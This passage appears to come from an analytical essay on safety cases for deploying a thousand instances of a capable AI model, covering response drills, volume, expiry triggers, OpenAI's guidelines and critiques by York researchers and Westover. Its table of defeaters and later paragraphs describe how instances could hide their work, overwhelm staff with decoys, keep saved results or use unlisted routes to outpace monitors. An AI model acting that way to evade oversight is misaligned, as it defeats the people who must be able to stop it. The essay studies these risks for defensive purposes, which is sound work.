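| Response | The developer permanently stops the project within 24 hours of its start. | Unannounced drills with a harmless project of the same length. | Instances hide their work, managers hesitate, or saved results survive. | Drills can test most of this. How managers would behave in a real emergency is judgement. |
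| Volume | Simultaneous and repeated attempts keep the total risk within the developer's limit. | Drills with many projects at once, a cap on the number of instances, and a count of attempts. | Decoys overwhelm the staff, or instances learn from failures that nobody notices. | Evaluators can test small groups. Extending the results to a thousand instances is judgement. |
| Expiry | The case lapses on 30 June 2027, or sooner if a listed event occurs. | Software that reduces the fleet to a tested size unless reviewers renew the case. | Nobody notices the event, or reviewers renew the case without checking it. | Evaluators can test the software. The date and the list of events are judgement. |

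The claim about routes is the weakest, and every other claim depends on it. If somebody finds an unlisted route that takes 20 hours, a 24-hour response is too slow, even if the minimum time for every listed route is accurate. Evaluators can search for such a route, and each unsuccessful search should make them somewhat more confident, but they can't say how many searches would be enough. Goemans and colleagues describe this kind of uncertainty as perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

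The claim about response is much easier to test. Evaluators could set a thousand instances to work on a harmless project, such as designing an imaginary city, with the same length and pattern of activity as the real one. They would not tell the monitoring team, and would measure how long it took to notice and stop the work. The drill should include a search for saved results, because if the team halts the instances but leaves 20 hours of finished work on a server, the project could resume from there.

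Even a perfect record in drills supports only a limited claim. If the team succeeds in 50 drills out of 50, evaluators can be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than about 6% of similar cases. To show with the same confidence that it would fail in fewer than one case in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 drills without a failure. Evaluators could test the automatic parts of the response that many times, but senior managers could not take part in that many drills.

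Volume adds risk partly because the chance that at least one project succeeds grows with the number of attempts. It also creates a queue for investigators. Suppose they check suspicious projects one at a time and need two hours for each. If a fleet starts a hundred projects at once, as it could by spreading out its idle instances, the investigators reach the last one after about 200 hours. Each project runs more slowly than a single large one because it has fewer instances, but with ten instances it still finishes in 190 hours. A team that can easily stop one project within 24 hours could therefore miss some of the hundred. Automatic pauses would help if the developer could tolerate the false alarms.

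Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the claims in their template are binary, so a claim with good evidence counts as simply true, and they suggest attaching probabilities. Suppose the doubts about the fragment's six claims were independent. A developer who was 90% sure of each claim would be only 53% sure of all six, and to be 95% sure of all six, it would need to be more than 99% sure of each. It is hard to see how a developer could be that sure of having thought of every route.

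### When the claims expire

The expiry date follows from the speed claim. At twice today's speed, the longest chain takes 50 hours, which leaves 26 hours after a 24-hour response. If the developer expects speeds to double in about seven months, the case should expire by then, even though the margin wouldn't disappear until speeds had more than quadrupled. LCS35 is a good reason to keep those 26 hours in reserve.

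The safety case needs more than an expiry date, because a new chip or a better program can arrive at any time. It should also lapse if the developer releases a new model, serves the current one more than twice as fast, raises the cap on instances or fails a drill. Outside events, such as someone publishing a shortcut for one of the steps, would also make it lapse.

Developers already use both kinds of trigger. OpenAI publishes safety reports on its models under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations in the European Union and California. It reassesses at least every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

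Requiring a report to be reassessed is weaker than having it lapse, because the old report stays in force if a busy team postpones the reassessment. Once a claim lapses, the deployment that depends on it has to shrink or stop until somebody makes the case again. This gives the developer a reason to avoid delay, which should make the review more likely to happen on time, though it also gives reviewers a reason to approve the renewal quickly.

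Events can overtake a review schedule. A six-month schedule would have been much too slow for two events in the summer of 2026 that OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes. One was a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face during a model evaluation. The other was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and strengthened its safeguards.

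### The 2026 dispute over safety cases

OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases address several of the defeaters in the fragment, although they concern training runs rather than deployed fleets. 卜 summarizes them for Chinese readers in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically. Someone from another team must look for flaws in the safety case, estimate the risk independently, and write a dissenting report, to which the training team must reply. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the run. OpenAI must also have a plan to pause all affected runs immediately if a discovery, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case.

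The automatic pause is probably the most useful of these for a claim about response time. If nobody answers an alert, the run pauses, so the developer knows the longest it can continue after an alert without a human decision. The pause doesn't help with a project that never sets off an alert. The dissenting report could help there, since someone outside the project may be more willing to look for a missing route.

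OpenAI acknowledges that it is difficult to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

Specialists in those older industries think AI developers have also borrowed the method badly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a 2026 conference paper by three University of York researchers, objects that AI safety cases mostly justify a decision to deploy a finished model. It argues that an aerospace engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not just because it passed its final tests. A safety case should develop with the system and stay in use until the system is retired. Otherwise it can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer already wanted to do.

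This criticism fits a serial-fraction bound well, because an analyst who calculates the minimum time once, shortly before release, has described only one model on one set of machines. The York researchers also point out that safety engineers first try to eliminate a hazard and reduce the remaining risk only if they can't eliminate it. For the example project, that would mean asking whether anyone needs to run a thousand instances together. If the developer limited groups to ten and could enforce the limit, even defenders who need a week would have 22 hours to spare.

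The paper objects more specifically that the novel-attacks branch of Goemans and colleagues' template places the evidence about monitoring and emergency plans directly under the claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk of such attacks, with no argument to connect them. The objection is fair, because monitoring makes an attack unlikely to succeed only if it leads to a timely response. The missing argument would have to compare the speed of the response with the speed of the attack, as the fragment does for identified routes.

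The AI Futures Project published a more fundamental objection on 30 November, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026). It criticizes a policy under which a company may deploy a model only if it can convince outside auditors that the model is safe, and must halt development if it can't. Westover argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The cases would rest on unprincipled judgements, and companies would be under heavy pressure to keep going, so they would probably continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

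Westover compares the policy to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find the brakes slower than expected. A safety case that relies on response time has the same weakness, because the developer in the example leaves the project possible and trusts its staff to stop it within the 100 hours. Westover also worries that a foreign government could steal the model, or the methods for building it, even if the company meets every condition for deployment. The thief would have no reason to obey the company's order to halt.

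The objection is strongest for capable models. If no instance or group of instances could ever complete a dangerous project, a developer wouldn't need to know how quickly its staff respond. But in the example, a single instance can finish the project in six weeks. A model that capable is already dangerous, and the developer is arguing only about whether someone will respond in time.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that writing out the claims at least exposes the weak premise. A statement that a thousand copies add no new danger is hard to challenge on its own. The fragment shows that the conclusion depends on a judgement about unknown routes, so reviewers know what to examine and what evidence would change their minds. For example, Greenblatt could challenge Anthropic's April bottleneck estimate because the company had given a number.

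Westover says companies and governments should develop a science of risk assessment. The disagreement is about what to do before that science exists. Westover would slow AI progress immediately with rules that don't depend on a safety case, such as barring companies from using a model for AI research until it is six months old. Such a rule would be much easier to check than a claim about every feasible route. Westover accepts that stopping for too long also has downsides, including delayed benefits and the possibility that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

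The reply about weak premises seems right, but it only justifies writing the fragment, not using it to deploy a thousand instances. If the claim about routes has little support, the safety case has failed, and someone has to be willing to say so. An auditor who sees the weakness may still approve the case under commercial pressure, as Westover expects. OpenAI's guidelines let each senior reviewer stop a training run, but those reviewers all work for OpenAI.
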